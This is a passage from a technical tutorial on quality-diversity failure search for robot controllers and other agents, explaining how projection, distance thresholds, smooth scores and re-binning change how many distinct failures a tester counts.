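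One could check whether the search explored more on twenty axes without any new runs. Each of the ten sums is the total of two neighbouring sums in the twenty-axis version, so the lists in the twenty-axis log can be placed in the ten-axis archive. If they cover far more than 2.35% of it, the search itself improved. If they cover about the same, the extra elites came from how the larger descriptor divides the same results.

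## Fewer axes or no fixed cells: projection, distance thresholds and smooth scores

A tester whose descriptor has hundreds of axes can reduce it to two and lay an ordinary grid over them, or drop the grid and compare failures by distance. Both methods avoid the huge numbers of cells and the oversized cells that many axes cause. The tester still has to decide how alike two failures must be to count as one, but does so through a different setting, which may be harder to spot.

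### Projecting thousands of numbers onto two axes

Zhao and colleagues reduced the number of axes in Q-DEG, the search behind the robot-controller results described earlier. Q-DEG varies 25 numbers that define a scene, such as the positions of the objects, the camera and the light, and the colour of the table. Some changes would alter the task, for instance by moving a bowl away from a plate when the instruction is to pick up the bowl next to the plate. An optimisation program then moves the objects by the smallest amount that makes the scene match the instruction again.

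The controller tries each scene four times, and the severity is the share of attempts that fail. If all four fail, Q-DEG sets the severity to 0, because the aim is to collect successful runs for training. Severity can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and a scene where the controller always fails scores the same as one where it always succeeds. A tester looking for the worst failures would have to change this rule.

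For the descriptor, Zhao and colleagues record the activations of the controller's last layer before the one that produces actions, at the start of each run. This gives 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 numbers, depending on the controller. One of the three controllers starts each action from random noise, so they compute its descriptor separately from a fixed starting point. Otherwise the same scene could fall in a different cell each time.

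They reduce these numbers to two with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. They fit PCA to 32 random scenes per task before the search begins, keep the first two directions, and divide the resulting plane into 100 by 100 cells. The two directions account for about 50% of the variance.

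The budget was 3,200 runs, or 800 scenes at four runs each, so at most 8% of the 10,000 cells can fill. If the 3,200 runs cover all ten tasks in the benchmark and each task has its own archive, the limit is 0.8% per archive. Few scenes would share a cell on a grid this fine unless their descriptors clustered tightly, since 800 points placed uniformly at random would fill about 769 cells.

The thresholds that steer the search, which Q-DEG takes from CMA-MAE, are also updated by few scenes. With Zhao and colleagues' α of 0.1, a cell must receive seven equally hard scenes before the reward for returning to it halves, which could happen in at most 114 cells. Unless the scenes crowded into a few cells, the search must have ranked them almost entirely by failure rate, as CMA-ES does. Q-DEG still found more varied scenes than CMA-ES, so either the scenes did crowd together or the restarts from stored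 scenes produced much of the variety.

Zhao and colleagues measured that variety by distance instead of cells. They passed the first image of each scene through DINOv2, a network that turns images into vectors, and averaged the cosine distance between all pairs of vectors. Q-DEG had the highest average for all three controllers. An average distance requires no choice of resolution, but it can fall when a search finds a new kind of failure. Among the ten invented failures, A2, B1 and C1 are 0.66 apart on average. Adding D1, which comes from a fourth fault, lowers the average to 0.53.

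They also counted the scenes in which the controller both failed and succeeded at least once, with near-copies counted separately. Sampling scenes uniformly over their whole permitted range gave only 0, 29 and 179 such scenes for the three controllers, because most of the scenes were so strange that the controllers failed every time.

Further training on the successful runs is a more practical test of what each search found. The table shows success rates averaged over the standard tasks and three sets of held-out scenes, one from each search method.

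| Controller | Before training | Random scenes | CMA-ES | Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 52.2% | 49.4% | 45.5% | 56.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.4% | 70.1% | 64.8% | 79.2% |
| π0.5 | 67.2% | 68.7% | 79.1% | 80.9% |

Q-DEG had the best average for each controller, but its lead over CMA-ES on π0.5 was small. All methods lowered success on the standard tasks, and Q-DEG lowered it least for π0-FAST and π0.5. These results support the search as a whole but do not test the projection, since no run used a different number of directions or a different grid.

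### What a projection can discard

Zhao and colleagues list the projection as a limitation of their method because it may discard information that matters for the task. For example, suppose the tester adds braking as a third axis for the ten invented failures, with a value of 0.7 for D1 and 0.2 for the other nine. Braking now clearly separates D1 from fault A. The first two directions of PCA on the three axes keep 85% of the variance but lose nearly all the information about braking, because only one failure in ten differs on it.

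| Pair | Distance on three axes | Distance after projection |
|---|---|---|
| A4 and D1 (different faults) | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| A1 and A4 (same fault) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

After projection, the pair from different faults is again closer together than the other pair, as it was before the tester added braking. PCA keeps the directions in which the descriptors vary most, whether or not they separate faults, and a rare fault adds little variance. Fitting PCA to random scenes before the search makes the problem worse, because those scenes may not include a rare fault.

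The resolution of a projected grid depends on the number of directions, the data used to determine them, and the intervals. Finer intervals cannot recover a difference that the projection removed. A tester can check for such lost differences by looking for pairs of failures that share a cell but lie far apart in the original descriptor space.

### Keeping failures a minimum distance apart

The second approach stores failures without any cells and requires them to be at least a distance *l* apart. Such archives predate the current interest in many axes. Bahlous-Boldi, Faldor and colleagues (2025), in *Dominated Novelty Search*, describe a common version, which handles each new failure as follows:

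1. Find the nearest failure already stored.
2. If it is farther away than *l*, store the new failure.
3. Otherwise, compute the novelty of both failures, which is the average distance to their *k* nearest neighbours. The new failure replaces the old one if it is more severe and more novel. If not, discard it.

To see the effect of *l* alone, we can use a simpler rule. We go through the ten invented failures from most to least severe and keep each one that is farther than *l* from all those already kept. The table shows how many failures this keeps from each fault.

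| *l* | Fault A | Fault B | Fault C | Fault D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.04 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.06 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Like cell width, *l* determines the count. Fault D disappears at *l* = 0.06 because A4 is 0.045 from D1. It returns at 0.10 because A2, which is 0.108 from D1, has eliminated A4. No value of *l* keeps exactly one failure from each fault.

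A distance threshold has an advantage over a grid when faults form separate groups. Let *r* be the largest distance between two failures of one fault, and *g* the smallest distance between two failures that need different repairs. If *l* lies between *r* and *g*, the archive keeps exactly one failure per fault, whatever the order of arrival. A grid with intervals in the same range can still split a fault. Without fault D, *r* is 0.148 and *g* is 0.497 in the example, so any *l* between those values gives the correct count of three. With fault D included, *g* is 0.045, which is below *r*, so no *l* is suitable.

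Outside that range, the order of arrival matters, unlike on a grid. Suppose *l* is 0.10 and the archive holds A4 when D1 arrives. The archive discards D1 because it is within 0.10 of A4 and less severe. If A2 later replaces A4, nothing in the archive is within 0.10 of D1 any more, but D1 is now only in the log.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues had to set *l* separately for each problem. For two-axis descriptors they used half the spacing of 1,024 points on a regular grid, so the grid's resolution determined the threshold. For a robot in a maze, the descriptor listed the robot's position, as two numbers, at up to 1,000 moments. They tried nine values of *l* between 0.0001 and 3 for each descriptor length and kept the best.

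| Positions recorded | Axes | Chosen *l* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10 to 40 | 20 to 80 | 0.5 |
| 50 and 100 | 100 and 200 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 3 |

The chosen threshold rose 300-fold, while the typical distance between random points grows only about 22-fold from 4 axes to 2,000. Scaling *l* with that distance would therefore have missed the best value by a wide margin. Container size control adjusts *l* during the search to keep the archive near a target size, so the tester sets that size instead of *l*.

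### Dominated Novelty Search

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues introduced Dominated Novelty Search to avoid both cells and thresholds. It keeps a population of fixed size *N* and judges each failure by how far it lies from the more severe ones:

1. For each failure, list all the failures that are more severe.
2. Measure its distance to each of them.
3. Average the distances to the *k* nearest. This average is the failure's competition score. A failure with none more severe gets an infinite score.
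4. Rank the old population and the new failures together by this score, and keep the top *N*.

A mild failure survives if nothing worse is nearby, and a failure with a worse near-copy drops toward the bottom. The table shows the scores of the ten invented failures.

| Failure | Severity | Score with *k* = 1 | Score with *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1.0 | infinite | infinite |
| B1 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
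| A2 | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| B4 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| A4 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| B3 | 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| A3 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| B2 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| D1 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| A1 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

A population of four keeps C1, B1, A2 and either B4 or B2, depending on *k*. D1 ranks ninth with either value of *k*, so the population would need nine places to include fault D. The method does better with E, the isolated failure from a fifth fault that the sliding boundaries and the Voronoi cells lost. The nearest failure more severe than E is C1, 0.21 away, so with *k* = 1, E ranks fourth and replaces B4.

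The choice of *k* matters here because so few failures compete, but Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues found no significant difference among the values of *k* they tried on a maze with 60 axes.

The experiments compared Dominated Novelty Search with MAP-Elites, a threshold archive and Cluster-Elites, which moves its cell centres toward the results found so far. To score all four fairly, the researchers placed each population in a separate tessellation with random centres. On three simulated walking tasks, Dominated Novelty Search beat the threshold archive and Cluster-Elites. It beat MAP-Elites on two of them, where obstacles or the robot's mechanics made parts of the map unreachable, and tied on the third, where a grid fitted the space well. In the mazes, it beat MAP-Elites for every descriptor length.

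Dominated Novelty Search does less well on other benchmarks. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, whose own method is described below, reports that it covered 8.1% of the cells on a four-axis linear projection, where the best methods covered over 98%. Unlike Dominated Novelty Search, those methods could use the gradient of the descriptor, which is the direction in which to change a solution to move it across the map.

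If every crash in a failure search has severity 1, none is more severe than another, so they all get an infinite score and can't be ranked. Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues (2026), in *From Admission to Retention*, use a version of the score that measures the distance to failures at least as severe. When severities are equal, this ranks crashes by distance from their nearest neighbours, which still spreads them out.

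### Entries that do not stay

On a grid, an elite leaves only when a worse failure lands in the same cell. In Dominated Novelty Search, a new failure anywhere on the map can push out an old one, as E pushed out B4 from 0.64 away. Entering the archive and staying in it are therefore separate events, and Calamita and colleagues measured both. They were interested in failure discovery but tested on three standard benchmarks: a jointed arm and two simulated walking robots.

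They created 256 new solutions per generation for 10,000 generations and varied the population size. Each generation produced one new candidate per place when there were 256 places, but only 0.06 when there were 4,096, so entries in the larger population had longer to establish themselves. At the intermediate size of 1,024, they checked which parents had offspring that entered the archive and which had offspring still there 1,000 generations later.

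Several properties of parents were related in opposite ways to whether their offspring entered the archive and whether they stayed there. The clearest was lineage depth, the number of reproductive steps between a solution and its earliest ancestor. Parents with short lineages tended to have offspring that entered, while parents with long lineages tended to have offspring that stayed. On one walking robot, a parent whose offspring stayed had a deeper lineage than a parent whose offspring did not in about 60% of comparisons with 256 places in the archive, and in about 70% with 4,096 places.

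This did not improve the search. Calamita and colleagues got about the same results from favouring parents with deep lineages, or shallow ones, as from random selection. A strong preference for high-scoring parents cut the QD score by 44% with 1,024 places and by 64% with 4,096. The highest score hardly changed, but coverage fell from almost 100% to 52%.

Capacity acts as the resolution here, because it determines how much crowding the archive tolerates. Calamita and colleagues warn that varying capacity doesn't isolate the effect of turnover, since it also changes the spacing of the entries and the coverage they can reach. More immediately for a tester, a fault can be in the archive after 5,000 runs and missing after 10,000, although a full log still holds it.

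### Archives that grow their own centres

Some archives keep Voronoi cells but let the search place the centres. Anne and colleagues did this for the videos of battles and wrestling matches described earlier, whose descriptors have 2,560 axes. Their method, Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites, gives each opponent its own archive of at most 25 cells. The first 25 results become the centres. After that, each new result goes through these steps:

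1. Measure its distance to the nearest centre.
2. Find the two centres that are closest to each other.
3. If the new result is farther from its nearest centre than those two are from each other, make it a centre and the elite of its own cell. Remove whichever of the two lies closer to the remaining centres.
4. Otherwise, let it compete on score with the elite of its cell.

Each replacement widens the smallest gap between centres, so the centres spread over the region that the search has reached. A new centre can also take over parts of neighbouring cells and leave one of them without an elite. The archive therefore keeps the result that created each cell as a reserve to fill it if this happens.

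Anne and colleagues found afterwards that they had reinvented a variant of Cluster-Elites. Cluster-Elites raises the number of cells on a schedule and updates their centres in batches, whereas their method keeps the number of cells fixed and updates the centres after every result.

The outcome depends on the order in which results arrive. Suppose an archive of this kind has four cells, uses straight-line distance and receives the ten invented failures.

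| Order of arrival | Final elites | Faults represented |
|---|---|---|
| A1 first, D1 last | A1, B4, C1, D1 | A, B, C, D |
| D1 first, A1 last | A2, A4, B4, C1 | A, B, C |

In the first order, the archive holds one failure from each fault, which none of the earlier tessellations achieved with so few cells. But it lacks A2 and B1, which are more severe than the elites it holds from their faults, because a new centre displaces an old cell however severe that cell's elite is. In the second order, A4 replaces D1 in the cell that D1 founded, so the archive loses fault D.

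The maximum number of cells determines the archive's resolution, and therefore the spacing. Anne and colleagues chose to set this number rather than a distance threshold because they consider a threshold harder to tune to each problem. A tester still has to guess how many kinds of behaviour there are, because an archive with 25 cells keeps 25 entries whether the agent has 3 faults or 300.

Anne and colleagues needed a fixed grid again to measure the results. They projected all the videos onto two PCA directions, which explained 22% and 10% of the variance, and counted filled cells on a 100 by 100 grid. Searches that used the video descriptors covered more of this grid than searches that used the units' positions or two hand-made statistics. This comparison is biased towards the video descriptors, because the grid was built from them. Better evidence comes from a separate tournament between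 the best solutions, in which the full method with video descriptors beat both alternatives.

### A score without cells

The methods so far decide which failures to keep. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, by Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, starts from a way to score a whole set of failures. Each failure acts like a lamp at its position in descriptor space, with a brightness equal to its severity. The light fades with distance, and at each point only the strongest light counts. For failures with severities *f*(1) to *f*(*N*) and descriptors *b*(1) to *b*(*N*), the light at a point *b* is:

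*v*(*b*) = the largest value over all *n* of *f*(*n*) × exp(−‖*b* − *b*(*n*)‖² / 2σ²)

The Soft QD score is the integral of *v* over the whole descriptor space. The kernel width σ sets how far each failure's influence extends. Two failures close together cover much the same area, so the second adds little to the score, while two distant failures each add almost their full severity. There are no cell boundaries, so moving a failure slightly changes the score only slightly.

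Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that as σ goes to zero, the score divided by (2πσ²)^(*d*/2), where *d* is the number of axes, approaches the sum of all the severities. This sum is the QD score on a grid fine enough to give every failure its own cell. For the ten invented failures, the limit is 7.5, the same as the QD score of the 50 by 50 grid. When σ is very large, all ten overlap and the divided score approaches 1.0, the severity of the worst failure. Increasing σ therefore moves the result from counting every failure toward counting only the worst, as increasing cell width does.

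The table shows this for two failures of severity 1. The lower bound in the last column is explained below.

| Distance between them | Soft QD score, divided as above | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 σ | 1.20 | 1.03 |
| 1 σ | 1.38 | 1.12 |
| 2 σ | 1.68 | 1.39 |
| 4 σ | 1.95 | 1.86 |

With σ at 0.05 and equal severities, A4 and D1 would count as 1.35 failures, and A1 and A4 as 1.68. For any σ, A1 and A4 again count as more distinct than A4 and D1, even though A1 and A4 come from the same fault.

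Hedayatian and Nikolaidis also prove that adding a failure or raising a failure's severity never lowers the score, whereas adding a failure can lower the average distance. The score is also submodular, meaning that a failure adds no more to a large set than to a smaller set within it. So if a tester builds a short list from a log by repeatedly picking the failure that adds most to the score, the list will reach at least 63% of the best possible score for its length.

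### Searching with the smooth score

The integral is hard to maximise directly, so Hedayatian and Nikolaidis replace it with a lower bound in three steps:

1. Write the strongest light at each point as the sum of all the lights, minus the overlap of every pair, plus the overlap of every three, and so on.
2. Drop everything after the pairs. The result can't exceed the true value.
3. Replace the overlap of each pair, which is the smaller of two lights, with their geometric mean. This is never smaller than the true overlap, so subtracting it keeps the result a lower bound, and its integral has an exact formula.

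Leaving out a constant factor and writing γ² for 8σ², this gives:

total severity − sum over all pairs of √(*f*(*i*) *f*(*j*)) × exp(−‖*b*(*i*) − *b*(*j*)‖² / γ²)

The first term pulls every solution toward a higher score, and the second pushes similar solutions apart. The SQUAD algorithm starts with 1,024 random solutions and improves them all by following the gradient of this expression. For each solution, it counts only pairs with the 16 nearest neighbours.

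The bound is a poor measure of a finished log. Ten identical failures of severity 1 have a divided Soft QD score of 1, but the bound gives 10 − 45 = −35, because it subtracts 1 for each of the 45 pairs and leaves out the corrections for larger groups. It becomes accurate as solutions spread out, which the search encourages, but it remains inaccurate when the failures in a log are clustered.

Using the bound to pick the best four of the ten failures gives C1, A2 and B1 at both γ² = 0.001 and γ² = 0.01. The fourth is A4 at the smaller value, which favours severity, and B4 at the larger one, which favours distance.

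Hedayatian and Nikolaidis compared SQUAD with several other methods on the linear projection, using lists of 1,024 numbers. Two of these methods, CMA-MEGA and CMA-MAEGA, are versions of CMA-ME and CMA-MAE that use gradients, and both used 10,000 Voronoi cells to guide their searches. After each search, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis sorted every method's results into 512 cells to measure coverage. They also computed the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct items in a set from how similar its members are.

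| Search | 4 axes: coverage | 4 axes: Vendi score | 16 axes: coverage | 16 axes: Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQUAD | 86.4% | 6.55 | 91.1% | 6.61 |
| CMA-MAEGA | 98.7% | 6.93 | 71.8% | 4.59 |
| CMA-MEGA | 99.5% | 7.61 | 99.8% | 3.73 |
| Dominated Novelty Search | 8.1% | 1.63 | 60.5% | 1.69 |

On 16 axes, CMA-MEGA had the highest coverage and SQUAD the highest Vendi score. SQUAD's solutions had the highest mean score of these four methods, 72.9 out of 100 against 58.1 for CMA-MEGA. The researchers attribute the decline of the cell-based methods to archives whose cells become too sparse to guide the search. CMA-MAEGA's coverage on 16 axes varied so much between runs that its QD score did not differ significantly from SQUAD's.

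The Vendi score depends on a kernel width, which Hedayatian and Nikolaidis set so that two random points in the descriptor space count as about 37% alike. This width is so broad that SQUAD's 1,024 solutions count as fewer than seven distinct ones. A narrower width would raise all the scores and could change their ranking.

In another test, the task was to copy Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring* using 1,024 circles, with five descriptor axes such as average circle size. SQUAD's 1,024 pictures filled 5.7% of 1,024 cells, or about 58, so each filled cell held about 18 pictures on average. The population size is therefore a poor guide to the number of distinct results.

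The width γ² needed tuning. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis set it to 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 for the linear projection with 4, 8 and 16 axes respectively, and to values as low as 0.01 elsewhere. Raising it from 0.001 to 50 on the painting task made the pictures more diverse but lowered their quality. Changing the number of neighbours between 4 and 32 made little difference, but without any neighbours the solutions collapsed into near-copies. Raising the population from 128 to 1,024 increased the QD score from 3,240 to 4,500.

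SQUAD's resolution also depends on how it handles axes that run from 0 to 1. It replaces each value *b* with log(*b*/(1 − *b*)), which stretches the ends of the axis. The step from 0.98 to 0.99 becomes about 18 times as long as the step from 0.50 to 0.51, so the method treats much smaller differences near the ends as distinct. Without this transformation, the QD score on the painting task fell from 5,090 to 2,960.

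SQUAD also requires gradients of both the score and the descriptor, which most agent simulators cannot provide. Each run on the linear projection used about a million evaluations.

### Many target points instead of cells

*Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* keeps the fading light but replaces the integral with a sum over a large number of target points, for example 10,000, spread across the descriptor space. For each target *b*(*m*), the value of a solution *x* with score *f*(*x*) and descriptor *b*(*x*) is:

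*f*(*x*) × exp(−‖*b*(*m*) − *b*(*x*)‖² / γ²)

No single solution can do well on every target, so the method looks for a set of *K* solutions, far fewer than the targets, in which each target has at least one solution that does well on it. One way to do this is to maximise the sum, over all targets, of the best value any solution in the set achieves. This sum approximates the Soft QD score at a finite number of points.

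Here, each fixed target goes to whichever solution serves it best, whereas CVT-MAP-Elites assigns each solution to the nearest fixed centre. The tester chooses *K*, γ and the positions of the targets. Ten thousand targets on twenty axes are as sparse as ten thousand cell centres, so a narrow γ would leave most solutions too far from any target to receive a useful signal.

### What remains to be set

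Distance thresholds and smooth scores remove fixed boundaries, which helps where faults form well-separated groups. Like projection, they still require a definition of what counts as near.

| Method | Settings that decide what counts as near | Limit on the number of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Projection and grid | directions kept, intervals | number of cells |
| Minimum distance | threshold *l* | none, unless the tester sets a target size |
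| Dominated Novelty Search | population size *N*, neighbours *k* | *N* |
| Growing centres | maximum number of cells | the same number |
| Soft QD and SQUAD | kernel width, population size | population size |
| Many targets | γ, number of solutions *K* | *K* |

A tester can convert a population size into a spacing between failures. If *N* failures spread evenly over a two-axis map of area 1, neighbours are about 1/√*N* apart, so a population of 1,024 has roughly the resolution of a 32 by 32 grid. On twenty axes, the same population has a spacing of about 0.71 if it covers the whole space, which is no better than a tessellation with 1,024 cells. These methods do better only when the failures occupy a small part of the space, because all their entries are then in that part.

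Every distance-based method needs its axes rescaled in the same way as for Voronoi cells. After rescaling, a threshold of 1 is a sensible start. With a kernel σ of about 0.25, two failures one unit apart count almost fully as separate failures.

When the population has a fixed size, the number of entries cannot serve as a result, because a full population always holds the same number. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, Anne and colleagues, and Hedayatian and Nikolaidis all went back to using cells to report coverage. A tester who searches without cells will also need to choose a tessellation after the search to count how many different failures it found.

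## Re-binning a finished search and reporting the count

Re-binning a search means sorting its saved log into the cells of a different tessellation. It measures how much of a reported count depends on where the cells are placed.

### Recounting a log and rerunning the search

Re-binning a finished search changes only the cells, so it tests only the measurement. Rerunning the search with the new cells also changes which failures enter the log. To separate the two effects, a tester can run the search once on a coarse grid and once on a fine one, then bin each log on both grids.

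| | Counted on the coarse grid | Counted on the fine grid |
|---|---|---|
| Search ran on the coarse grid | count 1 | count 2 |
| Search ran on the fine grid | count 3 | count 4 |

Counts 1 and 2 come from the same log and differ only because of the measurement. Counts 1 and 3 use the same cells and differ only because of the search. That difference includes the search's random variation, so each search needs several runs. When Fontaine and Nikolaidis plotted scores at 25 resolutions, they scored each search on the grid that had guided it, which corresponds to counts 1 and 4. The flat curve for CMA-MAE therefore reflects the combined effect of the search and the measurement.

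### When the saved elites are enough

Many programs save only the final archive. The tester can rebuild a coarser archive from it exactly if the two tessellations are nested, meaning that every fine cell lies inside a single coarse cell. To do this, the tester keeps the most severe fine elite within each coarse cell.

To see why this works, let *x* be the most severe failure the search ever found in a coarse cell. The fine cell containing *x* lies entirely within that coarse cell, so it has no failure more severe than *x*, and the fine archive holds *x* as an elite. No other fine elite in the coarse cell can be more severe, so the rule returns *x*. If two failures tie for most severe, the rebuilt archive may hold the other one, which is equally severe.

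In the invented example, the 10 by 10 grid holds nine elites. On the 5 by 5 grid, A2 and D1 share a cell, and so do B1, B2 and B3. Keeping the worst of each group gives the same six elites as the original 5 by 5 archive.

The reverse fails because the coarse archive has discarded failures, so the tester cannot recover the nine elites of the 10 by 10 grid, or fault D, from its six. Coarsening also fails if the grids are not nested. For example, the boundary of a 2 by 2 grid at 0.5 cuts through the middle column of the 5 by 5 grid. If the tester rebuilds the 2 by 2 archive from the six elites, the upper right cell holds B4, with severity 0.6, instead of B2, with severity 0.8.

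Two grids are nested if every boundary of the coarse one is also a boundary of the fine one. A 10 by 10 archive can therefore be used instead of the log to re-bin the search on a 5 by 5 or 2 by 2 grid, or on a 5 by 5 grid shifted by half the width of its own cells, but not on a 4 by 4 grid. Two Voronoi tessellations are almost never nested.

It is safest to save every evaluation. A log of 10,000 runs with 50 numbers each takes about 4 megabytes. The benchmark runs with 5.4 million candidates of 1,000 numbers each would take about 43 gigabytes, so a tester can instead keep a second, very fine archive that doesn't influence the search. Even that archive can't be re-binned along an axis that the tester thinks of later, so the log should include the signals used to compute the descriptor, such as the car's speed over time.

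### A procedure for testing a count

With the log at hand, a tester can check a count in four steps:

1. Count at several widths, from much wider to much narrower than the chosen one, and plot the count against the width.
2. At each width, shift the grid by random amounts and count again.
3. For a Voronoi archive, keep the number of cells and change the seed that places the centres.
4. To compare several searches, file all their logs in one common tessellation.

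A tester needs the second step even after choosing a cell width. If the 5 by 5 grid over the ten failures shifts by half a cell on both axes, its boundaries lie at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The count is still 6, but the cells belong to different faults.

| | Fault A | Fault B | Fault C | Fault D | Filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Shifted by half a cell | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

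The two totals agree by coincidence. Over all possible positions of a grid with cells 0.2 wide, the count is 6 in 26% of positions, 5 in 62% and 4 in 12%, with a mean of 5.1. The true number of faults is 4, but each fault gets exactly one cell in only 1% of positions. In the other positions with a count of 4, some faults are split between cells and fault D is hidden.

Shifting the cell boundaries also shows which failures remain elites at every position. The next table gives the share of positions in which each failure is an elite.

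| Failure | Share of positions |
|---|---|
| A2, B1 and C1 | 100% |
| B4 | 48% |
| A4 | 37% |
| B2 | 32% |
| D1 | 28% |
| B3 | 27% |
| A1 | 24% |
| A3 | 19% |

These shares add up to the mean count of 5.1. Three failures are certain to appear, and they come from three different faults, so a tester could report "at least three" with some confidence. The rest of the list is less helpful because B4 appears more often than D1, although B4 is a fourth case of a known fault and D1 is the only case of an unknown one.

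For Voronoi cells, the equivalent test is to build, say, ten tessellations with different seeds and re-bin the log in each. With several runs of the search, it helps to re-bin every run in every tessellation. Differences between tessellations for the same run come from the cells, and differences between runs in the same tessellation come from the search.

### Reading the curve of count against width

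Counts on grids that all start at 0 form a jagged curve. The ten failures give these counts on grids with 2 to 10 intervals per axis:

| Intervals per axis | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filled cells | 4 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The 6 by 6 grid fills fewer cells than the 5 by 5 grid, despite having more, because its boundaries happen to miss fault A. A finer grid can lower the count only if the two grids are not nested. If each coarse cell splits into smaller ones, every filled coarse cell contains at least one filled fine cell, so the count cannot fall.

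Averaging over grid positions removes the jaggedness. The table lists these averages next to the counts from the previous section's minimum-distance rule, which keeps only failures farther apart than a threshold.

| Width or threshold | Mean count over grid positions | Count with minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 7.1 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 5.1 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 4.1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 3 |

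The distance rule gives a plateau of three failures at every threshold from 0.15 to 0.54, which means that the log contains three groups with wide gaps between them. The grid average approaches three more slowly because some grid positions still cut through a group. A plateau is the best sign that a count describes something in the data, but the count is the number of groups in descriptor space, not the number of faults. Fault D lies inside the group formed by fault A, so the plateau is at three although there are four faults.

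Other logs have no plateau because their failures fill a region continuously. Suppose a car fails everywhere in a square covering a quarter of the map, and the log holds 800 failures scattered evenly over that square. The last column gives the count after the tester deletes a random half of the log.

| Width | Cells in the square | Filled, full log | Filled, half the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
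| 0.05 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| 0.025 | 400 | 346 | 253 |
| 0.0125 | 1,600 | 630 | 354 |
| 0.00625 | 6,400 | 752 | 388 |

At the two largest widths, halving the width multiplies the count by four. For a log of this kind, the count is proportional to *w*^(−*D*), where *w* is the width and *D* is the number of dimensions that the failures fill. This power law is a straight line with slope −*D* on a plot with logarithmic axes. A slope of −2 means the failures fill an area, and −1 means they lie along a curve, such as a critical speed for each road curvature.

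Such a log has no single number of distinct failures, because the count is 25 or 100 depending on the cell width the tester chooses. The area of the region is a better figure to report, since the count multiplied by the area of a cell is 0.25 at both widths.

At small widths the curve flattens again, toward 800, because the count is approaching the number of failures in the log. Deleting half of the log distinguishes this flattening from a plateau formed by well-filled groups, where the count would hardly change. At a width of 0.00625, the count falls from 752 to 388.

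### Why coverage depends on the width as well

The area estimate worked because the square's edges coincided with cell boundaries. In general, a cell counts as filled even if failures can reach only one corner of it, so wide cells exaggerate the region. The robot arm in the benchmarks can place its gripper anywhere within a circle that just fits inside the square map. The share of cells that overlap the circle depends on the grid:

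| Grid | Reachable share of cells |
|---|---|
| 5 by 5 | 100% |
| 10 by 10 | 88% |
| 20 by 20 | 86% |
| 100 by 100 | 80.24% |
| Limit of ever finer grids | 78.5% |

Fontaine and Nikolaidis calculated that a perfect search would score 80.24% on a 100 by 100 grid. It would score 88% on a coarser one, and as the cells shrink the score approaches π/4, the circle's share of the square. If the tester knows which region is reachable, they can divide by the number of reachable cells instead, but for an agent's failures that region usually isn't known.

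A limited budget has a larger effect on coverage. If 800 failures scatter evenly over the circle, they fill nearly all of the 88 reachable cells on the 10 by 10 grid but only about 760 of the 8,024 on the 100 by 100 grid. Coverage of the full grid drops from nearly 88% to about 8%.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis divide the QD score by the total number of cells "to make the metric invariant to archive resolution". It makes scores from different grids easier to plot together but does not make them invariant, because the result is coverage in another form:

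QD score / number of cells = coverage × mean severity of an elite

In their results for the flat score, for example, nearly every elite scores 100, and MAP-Elites has a normalised QD score of 47.07 and a coverage of 47.07%.

For nested grids and non-negative severities, the normalised score of a fixed log never rises when the cells become finer. Suppose each coarse cell splits into *r* fine ones. None of the *r* fine elites can be more severe than the coarse elite, so their severities sum to at most *r* times its severity, while the number of cells grows *r*-fold. The score stays the same only if all *r* cells contain failures as severe as the coarse elite. The ten invented failures score 0.90 on a 2 by 2 grid, 0.19 on 5 by 5, 0.07 on 10 by 10 and 0.003 on 50 by 50. Treating the score as independent of cell size is a reasonable approximation on the benchmarks, where millions of candidates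 can fill almost every reachable cell and neighbouring cells have similar scores.

### The same problem in geography

Geographers have long known that statistics for areas depend on how the areas are drawn, and call this the modifiable areal unit problem. The result can change when the number of areas changes, as when counties are combined into regions (the scale effect), or when the number stays the same but the borders move (the zoning effect).

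Yule and Kendall's textbook *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics* (1950) gives a classic example of the scale effect. They correlated wheat and potato yields across 48 English counties, then merged neighbouring counties and calculated the correlation again.

| Areas | Correlation of wheat and potato yields |
|---|---|
| 48 | 0.22 |
| 24 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.99 |

Openshaw and Taylor studied zoning in *A Million or So Correlation Coefficients* (1979), using the 99 counties of Iowa. The correlation between a county's share of older residents and its share of Republican votes was about 0.35. By grouping the counties into larger districts in different ways, they could make the correlation strongly negative or almost perfectly positive.

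In a failure archive, changing the cell width produces the scale effect, and shifting the grid or changing the seed produces the zoning effect. A county average hides variation among residents, whereas a cell keeps only its worst failure and so hides every milder one, including any with a different cause.

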